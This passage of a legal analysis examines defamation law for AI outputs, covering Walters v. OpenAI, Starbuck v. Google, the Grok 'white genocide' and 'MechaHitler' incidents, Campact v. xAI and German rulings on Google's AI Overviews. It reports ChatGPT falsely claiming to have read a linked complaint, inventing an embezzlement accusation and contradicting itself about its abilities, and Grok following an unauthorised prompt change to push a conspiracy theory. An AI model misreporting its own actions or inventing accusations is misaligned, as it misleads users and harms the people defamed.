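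The BBC apologised, and its head and top news executive resigned, but it denies defaming Trump. He sued for $10 billion in December 2025. *BBC Asks Judge to Dismiss Trump $10 Billion Defamation Suit* (Larson, 2026) reports that the BBC argued that the Florida court had no jurisdiction because the documentary was not distributed in the United States, and that the suit threatened free speech.

On 10 November 2026, Judge Jeffrey Kuntz allowed Trump's defamation claim against the BBC to proceed and dismissed a separate claim under Florida's law on unfair trade practices. ABC News' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026) makes clear that he did not rule on the merits. At this stage, Trump only had to make plausible allegations. Kuntz wrote that the BBC's edit "was not trimming around the edges but creating something different", and he took the distance between the two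 passages as a sign that the BBC knew or should have known that the result was untrue. The same reasoning would count against someone who cropped out a prompt directly above the reply, since they would almost certainly have read the prompt.

Kuntz also gave some weight to earlier BBC errors about Trump, even though Trump had not alleged that the documentary's makers were involved in them. Those errors are weaker evidence, because a public figure has to prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice.

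*Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the BBC plans to argue that Trump must prove he "did not foment or incite" the riot. ABC argued similarly when it pointed to Price's real wealth. The Ninth Circuit's answer to ABC does not bind a court in Florida, but *Masson* does. The trial is due to start in Fort Lauderdale on 3 May 2027.

Trump has also said that AI generated the words in the extract, but Sanders notes that this is false. The recordings are authentic, and Trump's legal complaint is about how the BBC joined them.

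### Who could sue when someone misquotes a model

California's libel statute protects "any person" against hatred, contempt, ridicule and injury in their occupation. A language model is not a legal person, so the statute does not protect its reputation and it cannot sue, though people might be able to.

The developer or operator might sue, since companies can sue for libel. In *Jameel v Wall Street Journal*, the House of Lords refused to make companies prove financial loss, as Swan Turton's *Reynolds defence is reviewed by the House of Lords* explains, though Parliament tightened the law in 2013. A company suing over the villain's line would first have to persuade a court that the excerpt said something about the company and not just its product, for instance by leading readers to infer that it had knowingly released a dangerous system. It would then have to prove that this was false, that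 the excerpt had hurt its reputation and that the publisher was at fault. In the United States, a well-known AI developer would probably count as a public figure and have to show actual malice. The company could use its log to prove what the prompt was, but not what a journalist knew about it.

The company could instead claim that the excerpt disparaged its product. In English law, this is called malicious falsehood. The sweetener maker Ajinomoto sued the supermarket Asda for it over food labels that read "no hidden nasties". Claimants must generally prove malice, and often financial loss.

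American courts also give product reviewers some leeway. In a case over a *Consumer Reports* review of Bose loudspeakers, the U.S. Supreme Court protected an inaccurate description because the reviewer was trying to put the experience of listening into words. In *Masson*, it later refused to extend that protection to quotations, which it said let the subject "speak for himself". A judge would have to decide whether quoting a chatbot is more like quoting an interview or describing a loudspeaker. The interview is the better comparison for this purpose, even if nobody is speaking, because the output is already in words and the publisher can reproduce it without interpreting anything.

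The user who wrote the prompt may have a stronger claim. In Cole's case, the newspaper would have quoted the chatbot accurately, and Cole would be complaining about what readers inferred from the quotation. Under California law, a publisher can be liable for arranging true facts so that they imply something false and defamatory. Schroeder cites a case in which an antique dealer sued over a broadcast that never called him a dealer in stolen goods but gave viewers good reason to think he was one. Price's claim of this kind failed because nothing in ABC's report suggested that he had committed a crime.

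Cole would have to prove that reasonable readers would conclude he was planning a burglary, that this was false, and that the newspaper had been careless. If the chatbot's advice had come up in court, the newspaper could invoke its privilege to report on trials. That defence would be much weaker if the jury had also seen Cole's request for a detective story and the newspaper had left it out.

A third person named in the output could also sue. Suppose a user asks a model for a comic sketch in which a real head teacher, Ms Doyle, steals the school's Christmas fund. The user then posts only the line "Doyle took the money." Doyle would have to prove that readers would recognise her and take the line as fact, that she did not take the money, and that the user was at fault, but she would not have to prove that anyone had misrepresented the model.

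The prompt would still matter, because it affects whether readers believe the accusation. Kennedy discussed a California case in which a television critic printed an invented conversation involving a station executive, and the court held that no reasonable reader would have thought it real. The full sketch about Ms Doyle might get the same protection, but the user removed the part that showed it was a joke. Her claim would be against the user, whereas the plaintiffs in *Walters v. OpenAI* and *Starbuck v. Google* sued the companies whose models had generated false descriptions of them.

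Many misleading excerpts would give no company, user or third person a defamation claim. A post that attributes "Machines should replace humanity" only to "an AI", for example, identifies none of them. Its readers may form a false belief about language models, but defamation law compensates people for damage to their reputations, not for being misled.

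## Walters v. OpenAI and Starbuck v. Google: defamation with and without the full exchange

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in Georgia over a false accusation of embezzlement made in a single chat. He lost in May 2025, after lawyers had examined the chat and questioned the man who read it. Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware over a long series of accusations. In July 2026 a judge let that case continue, although the court had not seen the prompts.

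### The exchange of 3 May 2023

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun-rights news site AmmoLand and was on the foundation's board at the time, wanted ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. He had already read a press release about it. Walters, a friend of Riehl's for more than a decade, had no part in the lawsuit.

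OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) uses the company's log to describe what followed. Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then closed that chat and pasted only the complaint's web address into a new one. The version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection. ChatGPT replied that it could not read or retrieve documents and advised him to consult a lawyer.

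Riehl sent the address again with no other text. This time ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit accusing the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer of embezzlement. Riehl asked once more whether it could read the link, and ChatGPT said yes and named Mark Walters as the defendant. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT produced one. It also generated the full text of a complaint in "Gottlieb v. Walters", a case that does not exist. Alan Gottlieb heads the foundation.

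Riehl searched online for the accusations and found nothing. The case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. About half an hour after the first refusal, he asked about news reports, and ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He then telephoned Gottlieb, who told him the story was "completely made up". Riehl also emailed Gottlieb screenshots, with a note describing "this crazy reply having nothing to do with the case". He took about an hour and a half to establish the error, according to the ABA Journal, and he never published the accusation.

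Just after 18:00 by the log's timestamps, Riehl returned to the chat and challenged the answer. ChatGPT replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint by Gottlieb against Walters.

The next day Riehl and Walters each entered the same prompts, and neither got the accusation again. Identical prompts can produce different outputs, so this doesn't cast doubt on the log. Two attempts are also too few to estimate how often other users might have received the same story.

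### What the complaint left out

Walters sued in June 2023. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023), OpenAI objected that he had quoted only part of the transcript, leaving out the first refusal and Riehl's later message calling the answer completely false. OpenAI attached the chat to its court papers and cited a case in which the judges considered an entire book because the plaintiff was suing over a statement in it.

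Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, although the court had been shown the missing messages. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) gives no reasons, so it is unclear what she thought of the messages.

OpenAI's account of the chat was selective too. The company argued that ChatGPT had "repeatedly" told Riehl it could not access the complaint, and it listed the replies it said showed this. By the timestamps in OpenAI's footnotes, only one of them, the first refusal, came before the accusation against Walters. The list also includes a sentence in which ChatGPT said it did not have access to the file system of websites. In the next sentence of the chat, ChatGPT said it could "access and analyze the text content of files that are publicly accessible". OpenAI quoted that sentence earlier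 in the memorandum but left it out of the list. The foundation had posted its complaint on a public website, so the full reply gave Riehl reason to think ChatGPT could read it.

Neither memorandum mentions a system prompt. Riehl could not have seen one, so it would not have affected how he understood the output. It could have helped explain why the model generated a false summary after first refusing.

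### Why Walters lost

On 19 May 2025 Cason gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, sets out three grounds.

The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Georgia law asks whether someone could reasonably understand the words as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason decided that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have understood them that way. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge had a cutoff date. OpenAI had warned users about errors. Riehl had seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional" answers before, and he knew what the real lawsuit was about.

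The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent facts was careless, but Cason answered that this rule would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters was also a public figure on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice, a higher standard than the carelessness he had failed to prove.

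The third was damages. Walters had testified that he was not claiming any harm. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires for punitive damages.

The first ground depended heavily on material outside the excerpt Walters sued over, but only some of that material was in the chat. Anyone who read the second chat from the start would see ChatGPT say it could not read a document and then describe that document in detail. OpenAI's expert called such things "red flags". That chat would not show that Riehl had the real complaint, that an earlier chat had summarised it correctly, or that he knew Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. Those facts came from Riehl's testimony and other records.

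Each side also quoted Riehl's testimony selectively. OpenAI emphasised that he had immediately recognised the answer as "not accurate". *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quoted him calling the output "very convincing" and saying, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl had disbelieved ChatGPT's message that it had no internet access, because ChatGPT also claimed to have access.

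These statements are compatible. Riehl knew at once that the answer did not describe the Ferguson complaint, but he suspected for a while that ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit, one against Walters. OpenAI argued in a footnote that this suspicion was unreasonable and that Walters had not based his claim on it.

Cason was therefore right that Riehl did not believe the output by the end of the afternoon, but Riehl may have believed it midway through. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's reasoning that a user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". But people who try to verify an accusation usually think it might be true. A judge who decides a case without a trial must also view disputed facts in favour of the side resisting judgment. These problems make the first ground the weakest of the three, though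 Walters would have lost on either of the others.

The two sides also disagreed about who had made the accusation. OpenAI argued that it had published nothing, because under its terms of use Riehl owned the output and had to take responsibility for anything he published. It also compared ChatGPT to the spellchecker in a word processor, which is a poor comparison because Riehl neither wrote the accusation nor asked for one. Walters's lawyer wrote throughout that OpenAI itself had "told" Riehl about the alleged embezzlement. In Goffman's terms, OpenAI treated the user as author and principal, while Walters treated the company as both. None of the three grounds that Loeb & Loeb describe settled who had made the accusation.

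### Disclaimers as context

Throughout the chat, a notice below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The notice was not in the model's context, but Riehl could see it, and it counted in OpenAI's favour. A copy of the messages pasted into an email would not include it.

Cason considered this general notice together with ChatGPT's message that it could not open the link, but they are very different as evidence. The notice appeared beside true and false answers alike. If 95 out of 100 answers of some kind are correct, a user who takes the notice seriously will expect five errors but still has good reason to believe any particular answer. The message about the link concerned the document that Riehl wanted summarised. A program that cannot read a document will almost certainly summarise it wrongly unless it has the information from somewhere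 else.

Walters argued that the warnings counted against OpenAI because they proved the company knew its product generated falsehoods. He compared them to the disclaimer of a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…" He also cited a Georgia decision holding that calling a story fiction does not protect the writer if readers could still reasonably take it as fact. Cason instead treated the warnings as a sign of care.

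Goldman points out that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. The think tank AEI sees a benefit, because the ruling gives companies a reason to disclose problems with their products. The ruling may also give them less reason to fix those problems, since adding a notice takes little effort. The judgment does not establish that a notice is enough by itself, because Riehl had many other reasons for doubt.

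### Twenty-two outputs without prompts

Starbuck's case began with far less context. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 outputs from Google's AI products, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The listed outputs include claims that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had a criminal conviction for violating a restraining order, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Four placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Starbuck alleges that all 22 are false, and Google does not contend that any is true.

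Each entry gives a date and, in most cases, a one-sentence paraphrase. The list does not include the prompts or the recipients of the outputs. Google objected that Starbuck had not alleged who received the outputs "or under what circumstances". It also complained that he had not disclosed the prompts, according to Particle News' *Google Moves to Dismiss Robby Starbuck Defamation Suit Over AI Outputs*.

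Google first responded publicly that the lawsuit mostly concerned errors in its earlier chatbot, Bard, and that it had addressed those errors in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025). Starbuck had complained in 2023 that Bard linked him to a white supremacist. But all 22 outputs in the list date from 2025, after he had written to Google's legal department twice.

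Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the facts the plaintiff alleges and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. The case continues if the plaintiff could win, even if a win isn't likely. Federal courts are stricter and require a plausible claim.

This standard determined how Adams treated each gap in the record. Starbuck alleged that two people had approached him about what Google's AI had told them. He did not name them, and Adams did not require him to. Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced some of the outputs Starbuck relied on. Adams would not assume this, because that would have meant drawing an inference in Google's favour.

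Google also asked Adams to take judicial notice of its disclaimers, that is, to accept them as fact without the usual evidence. Adams declined. The disclaimers were not in the complaint or attached to it, so the judge could not tell how they were worded, how prominent they were, or whether people who asked about Starbuck had seen them.

The judge applied the same approach to Starbuck's letters to Google's legal department, which neither side had filed. Google argued that Starbuck should have set out the letters' contents. Adams found it possible that Starbuck had identified the same false claims in them and that the people responsible at Google had then done nothing. If so, that would support a finding of actual malice.

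Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished it because it was decided after discovery, when the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. Cason therefore had a record, which Adams lacked, of which warnings Riehl had seen and what he had made of the output. The claims also differed. Delaware law does not require the recipient of a false statement to have believed it, and Starbuck alleges that Google had notice of the problem and designed its AI to defame him. Walters had offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false.

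In both lawsuits, the plaintiff got past the first stage without giving the court a full account of the exchange, though this proved nothing against the companies. In *Walters*, the fuller record later supplied one of the three grounds for judgment. Such a record could matter even more in Starbuck's case. If Google's logs showed that he had received all 22 outputs himself and that nobody else had seen them, his claim would fail for lack of publication. His case would be much stronger if other users had asked ordinary questions about him and received the same accusations. At the hearing, his lawyer acknowledged that identifying the two people who had approached him would probably be a problem.

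Adams did not decide whether Google is the speaker of what its AI generates. For the purposes of the motion, Google accepted that an AI output can be defamatory. German courts have dealt with a company's responsibility more directly.

### A model's statements about itself

Two of Starbuck's allegations rest on outputs in which Google's AI described itself. It "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and it "admitted" to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google executives dislike.

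The user figure was important to the ruling because it suggested that many people had read something false about Starbuck, while the list of 22 outputs showed only what the AI had generated, not who had read it. Adams inferred that at least some of those people had received at least some of the listed outputs. Google argued that Starbuck could not accuse its AI of constantly making things up and then ask the court to believe this number. Adams thought this argument assumed that the AI never produced true statements. The system might have tracked its users, counted them correctly and reported the count without manipulation by Starbuck.

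The judge applied the same reasoning to the alleged bias, allowing that the AI might have examined its own programming, found the bias there and reported it accurately. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery, and left both sides free to investigate how the "admission" came about. Adams did not find that either statement was true.

Both are poor evidence by themselves. A language model can report how many people received a claim only if it has that information, for example from a tool that searches the company's records. Without that information, it can still generate a number when asked. The precision of 2,843,917 doesn't show that it is a real count. The case number ChatGPT gave Riehl was also precise, but it belonged to a different lawsuit.

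The prompt matters even more for the statement about bias. If a user had suggested that Google built the AI to harm conservatives, the model's agreement would be almost no evidence that it had. An unprompted statement would be somewhat more informative, but the model would still need a source of information about how Google designed it. Internal instructions, training records and testimony from employees would be much better evidence.

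The Walters chat shows how unreliable such statements can be. According to the times in the log, ChatGPT made contradictory claims about its own abilities in less than an hour.

| Time | What ChatGPT claimed | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|
| 15:48 | It could not access the internet or read documents | Yes |
| Before 16:18 | It had reviewed the document at the link | No |
| Before 16:18 | It could read the link | No |
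| 16:19 | Its knowledge ended in September 2021 | Yes |
| 16:30 | It could read publicly accessible files on the internet | No |

Nobody could have told which claims in the chat were true just by reading it. OpenAI used a sworn statement and an expert's report to establish that this version had no internet connection. That independent evidence allowed Cason to treat the first refusal as an accurate warning. Starbuck will need the same kind of evidence for the two "admissions".

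### Readers who see only the accusation

Cason asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood, but an output can reach many people besides its first reader. When Riehl emailed his screenshots to Gottlieb, he explained that the reply was wrong. If he had instead posted only the paragraph about Walters, his followers would not have had the real complaint, the first refusal or the notice under the text box, and many would not have known that Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. Riehl's reasons for doubt would not have protected Walters's reputation with them.

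Riehl would then have been an obvious person to sue, since he knew the accusation was false. OpenAI's liability would have been less clear. American courts sometimes hold the original publisher responsible for repetition it could have foreseen, and people routinely share what chatbots generate. OpenAI could have pointed to its terms, which make users responsible for what they publish, but a contract with one user does not normally take away another person's right to sue.

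This objection limits how far *Walters* applies to other cases, but it does not show that Cason reached the wrong result. Riehl had not spread the accusation as true, and Walters claimed no harm. According to the media-law blog Inforrm (2026), the harder cases are likely to involve wider circulation of AI output and greater reliance on it. It also says that disclaimers may carry less weight as people come to trust these systems and check them less.

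Some first readers will also know much less than Riehl did. Starbuck says two people approached him, one asking whether the assault allegations were true and the other believing he had taken part in the Capitol riot.

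## Grok and Google's AI Overviews: when the company is treated as the speaker

On 14 May 2025, the chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about white people in South Africa. Elon Musk's company xAI is both Grok's developer and its operator on X. When X users tag @grok in a thread, its reply appears publicly below their post. Readers could see the question and the answer, but nothing that explained how one had led to the other.

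### The altered prompt of May 2025

xAI gave its explanation the following evening. In a post that Gizmodo quotes, it traced the replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the statement as IT-Online reproduces it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change had got round the company's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

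xAI neither named the person nor disclosed what the altered instruction said. When users asked Grok about it, the model generated a version of its own, in which it had to accept the theory as real and bring it up even when nobody had asked. This is somewhat better evidence than ChatGPT's claims about its abilities in the Walters chat, because a model can copy text that is in its context. But it could also have made the instruction up to fit what users were telling it.

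According to xAI, an instruction produced the answers, and the people who asked the questions had nothing to do with them. Even a complete transcript would have left out that instruction.

xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without a review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and where anyone can see the recorded changes to a file.

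### "MechaHitler" and the three explanations

The second incident came less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code behind @grok. Over the next 16 hours the account posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused the account's replies on the evening of 8 July.

Musk first attributed the replies to users, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) also quotes him as saying that it had been "manipulated". However, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references.

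xAI's apology of 12 July blamed the company's own code. Old code that should no longer have been in use had made @grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to the text in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company added that this was "independent of the underlying language model".

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces the more detailed part of the statement. xAI had removed parts of the instructions to see whether Grok's behaviour changed, and had singled out three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instructed it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI wrote that together these lines led Grok to put engaging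 the user above its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings in a thread, including hate speech.

This partly agrees with Musk's first explanation. Grok complied with users because its instructions were to match them, and some users then supplied extremist posts to match. But on the day of the apology, Musk offered a third explanation, quoted by Maginative. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". That is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the model was not at fault.

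The ablations can't settle the disagreement. They compare two probabilities:

P(extremist reply | thread, with the three lines) and P(extremist reply | thread, without them).

If the first is much higher, the lines contributed to this model's behaviour. But another model might not have praised Hitler even with the same lines, so xAI would have had to test that too before it could rule out its own model as a cause. Most likely, users, instructions and training all contributed, and xAI was responsible for the instructions and the training.

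### What the published prompts let outsiders check

xAI's GitHub page lists "Prompts for our Grok chat assistant and the `@grok` bot on X". xAI published the first of them in May 2025, including its instruction to @grok, "You are extremely skeptical". According to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were among the very few major AI companies that had made their system prompts public.

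One way outsiders have used the prompts is to track changes to them. In July 2025, after users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes responded to "What do you think?" by searching for Musk's views, Willison saw in the GitHub record that xAI had added a line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

*Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological bias in language models, used the Grok 4 system prompt as its neutral baseline. That prompt includes an instruction to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar prior interactions produced by Grok" that appear in the model's search results, so Grok's old posts can evidently become part of the context for new ones.

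Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending the politically correct, which xAI's apology blamed for the July posts, does not appear in the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically. Anyone who checked GitHub on 8 July to find out why Grok was praising Hitler would have read an incomplete set of instructions without knowing it.

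Even an accurate collection of the prompts would show only the standing instructions, not the posts and web pages that Grok retrieved for a given answer or which version of the model was running. In May 2025 Grok also produced output questioning the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the unauthorised change was responsible. Publishing the prompts did not settle that question, which only a log of what the model received at the time could answer.

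Willison's post began with a report that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, refused to show its system prompt. In updates, he added that the apparent refusal might have been a display fault, and that the text that sometimes leaked might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. He concluded that outsiders couldn't tell whether either explanation was right.

A fair quotation of a "MechaHitler" post would include the posts above it in the thread, which the person quoting could see. It was up to xAI to disclose the rest of the missing context. In *Price v. Stossel*, by contrast, ABC had the whole sermon it was quoting from, but its viewers did not.

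### Campact v. xAI

A month after the "MechaHitler" posts, a more mundane reply from @grok led to a court order. On 6 August 2025, the account answered a German user, @LEFreunde, with a list of organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which according to the reply received a high share of its money from the federal government. The reply cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports. Campact is funded by private donations and denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

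According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, Campact found out about the exchange because it was visible to everyone on X. If the user had asked the same question in a private chat, only the user would have seen the answer, and Campact would probably never have known about it.

On 23 September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court prohibited xAI from spreading the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg 2025, case 324 O 461/25). The court reasoned that an average reader would understand the reply to mean that Campact receives public money. This was a statement of fact and damaging in its context, so xAI had to show that it was true. xAI had an opportunity to respond but submitted nothing, so the judges treated the statement as false.

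The judges then decided that it did not matter that an AI had generated the words, because users of X still read a post as a factual claim when a chatbot produced it. Grok also describes its own statements as based on facts, so the judges expected users to give them particular weight. Such trust may be misplaced. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of Grok's use on X, cites research in which Grok's responses agreed with professional fact-checkers only 54.5% of the time. But the harm to Campact depended on what readers believed, whether or not they should have believed it.

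The court attributed the statement to xAI in two sentences. It said that xAI, as operator of the account, had to answer for the AI-generated statements on it, and that xAI had "in any event" made them its own by presenting them there. German courts developed this idea of adoption for websites that display other people's content and appear to take responsibility for it. The phrase "in any event" suggests that the judges saw no need to decide whether the text had been xAI's own from the start. In Goffman's terms, they treated xAI as the principal without identifying the author.

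The order does not reproduce the user's question or discuss how it affected the answer. The reply opens with "some examples", so the user had probably asked for examples of state-funded bodies. That would explain why the reply was a list, but not why it included Campact.

### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model generates and Google displays above its ordinary search results. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I held Google directly liable for two of them (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26).

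A Munich publishing house and one of its companies brought the case. In January 2026, a search for the publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It falsely linked the publisher to other firms, listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about somebody else, which did not mention the claimants.

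The publisher's lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The overview later changed so much that it warned readers not to confuse the publisher with one of the dubious firms.

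Google argued that it was merely displaying other people's information. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a search engine that just helps people find other websites has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation of the law. It reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and that their operators usually have no contact with the people who write the pages.

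The Munich judges found that neither reason applied. People can find their way around the internet without AI Overviews, because the ordinary results are still there. Google can also check an overview without contacting anybody, by comparing it with the pages it cites. The overviews had their own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence how it worked, so the judges concluded that the overviews were Google's own content.

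The court also reasoned that if Google had to remove only obvious violations, some victims would have no remedy. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked pages over the supposed connection with the dubious firms, because none of those owners had asserted it.

The judgment is narrower than the phrase "own content" suggests. The judges raised the possibility that Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but did not decide the point because Google had received two. The law firm SKW Schwarz reads the decision as setting a low threshold for attributing AI text to a company, at least where the text does more than summarize its sources. An overview that accurately summarized one false article would be a harder case. But the court held Google responsible for some criticisms that might have come from customer reviews, because the overview had reworded them.

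The claimants also had to quote the overviews accurately. They asked the court to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner, but the judges refused because neither overview contained that statement. At most, readers might draw that conclusion, and Google did not have to anticipate every conclusion readers might draw.

### Queries, links and immunities

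Google objected that the requested ban was too vague because it did not specify the search terms. The court replied that the claimants had attached the overviews, so it was clear which words they were complaining about. It also noted that Google's autocomplete suggested "scam" to anyone who typed the publisher's name. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice had limited Google's liability for such suggestions, but the Munich judges thought an overview went well beyond them because it answers the user's question rather than suggesting a search.

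Google also argued that users can see from the links that an overview draws on other websites, and that they know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check the information, but held that a false statement does not become lawful because further research would disprove it. German courts take the same approach to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, provided that the headline makes a complete statement by itself. The judges found that the overviews made complete statements and gave no indication that the information might be unreliable. They also noted that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link before believing an overview.

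The German view is far less favourable to publishers than the English decision in *Charleston*, which assumed that a reader goes on from the headline to the article. It also gives less weight to general warnings than the American judge did in *Walters*. It is more realistic about how people use search results, since an overview is meant to spare them from reading the pages below.

Google invoked the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives immunity to companies that store other people's content. The court held that this immunity did not cover Google's own statements. Even if it had, it would not have ruled out an injunction, because the Act lets national courts order a company to end an infringement.

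Google had some claim to freedom of expression. The court classified the remark about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. But it gave that protection less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction. This is in some tension with the court's decision to hold Google responsible for the overview as its own statement. The two positions are compatible if a company can be responsible for words without holding the view they express, much as a newspaper can be liable for a reader's letter.

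### Elicited words and predicted text

The companies' best reply would be that the user prompted the output and the model only predicted the words. If a company were liable for every output, it could be sued over statements that the user, or even the claimant, had dictated. Also, nobody at the company chose the words, believed them or read them before they appeared.

LG Hamburg did not have to address this reply, because xAI filed nothing. The court's reasoning still answers the point about prediction. If readers take a post as a statement of fact, it can damage a reputation however the words were produced, and the company chose to show them the post under its own account name. The order does not address elicitation.

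LG München I went further, although Google's argument was about automatic display, not prediction as such. The judges treated automation as a reason to hold Google responsible, because nobody else controlled the algorithm. They also considered whether the user had elicited the answer, but the facts made that question easy. Someone who searches for a company's name and "scam" may well make an accusing answer more likely, but is usually trying to find out whether there is anything to worry about. The false link to other firms was neither in the query nor on the cited pages.

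Neither court considered a user who dictates the statement. But the Munich judgment takes a relevant principle from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, that a statement's meaning depends on its wording, its linguistic context and the surrounding circumstances, as far as the audience could recognise them. Suppose @LEFreunde had told Grok to repeat the sentence "Campact lives on federal money", and Grok had done so directly below. Readers of the thread would see the instruction and understand that Grok was repeating the user's words. xAI would then have a good defence, but it could still lose, because German law can also prohibit people from spreading someone else's false claim.

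By the same principle, a hidden system prompt does little to help a company's defence. The instruction to match the tone of a thread may explain why Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but readers couldn't see the instruction, so it couldn't change what the post meant to them. It would also be a strange defence for xAI, which gave Grok the instruction.

### Interim rulings and a third case

Both courts ruled in interim proceedings, which exist to stop harm quickly. Claimants need only make their case credible, for example with a sworn statement, and a later trial can reach a different result. The Hamburg judges decided without a hearing. Heise's *LG Hamburg* notes that xAI could still contest the order and that the main proceedings were pending. The Munich judgment carries more authority because the judges heard Google's arguments at a hearing, but it is still a first-instance decision. The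 publisher and Campact asked only for the statements to stop, and German law does not require fault for such an order. Neither court decided whether a company must pay damages for what its model generates.

Google announced in June that it would appeal against the Munich judgment (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters, 2026). A spokesperson said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not the way AI Overviews work in general. The company also said that the overwhelming majority of the overviews are accurate. Even if that is true, it would not help the publisher, which complained about two inaccurate overviews.

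On 24 September 2026 the Aachen Regional Court, also in interim proceedings, applied the Munich reasoning to another Google product without waiting for the appeal. The case concerned AI Mode, a part of Google's search engine that generates longer answers. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case (8 O 268/26). A search for a doctor's name and the German word for suspension from work produced a text that attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits to the doctor, all of which concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google declined to act.

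The Aachen judges reasoned that Google could easily have checked the answer, because its own AI would have identified the error if given the doctor's objections. That assumption is risky because models readily agree with whoever is asking. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, would be a better test.

Pfitzer, a lawyer, advises people in the doctor's position to save screenshots that show the search term, the date and the time. The answers change from one search to the next, and it may be impossible to reproduce one by the time a case reaches court.

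## Tremblay v. OpenAI and Concord v. Anthropic: must the unused test prompts be disclosed?

Lawyers who test a model before suing its developer can include only the results that help their case in the complaint, much as a user who gets two hundred replies can post only the sinister one.

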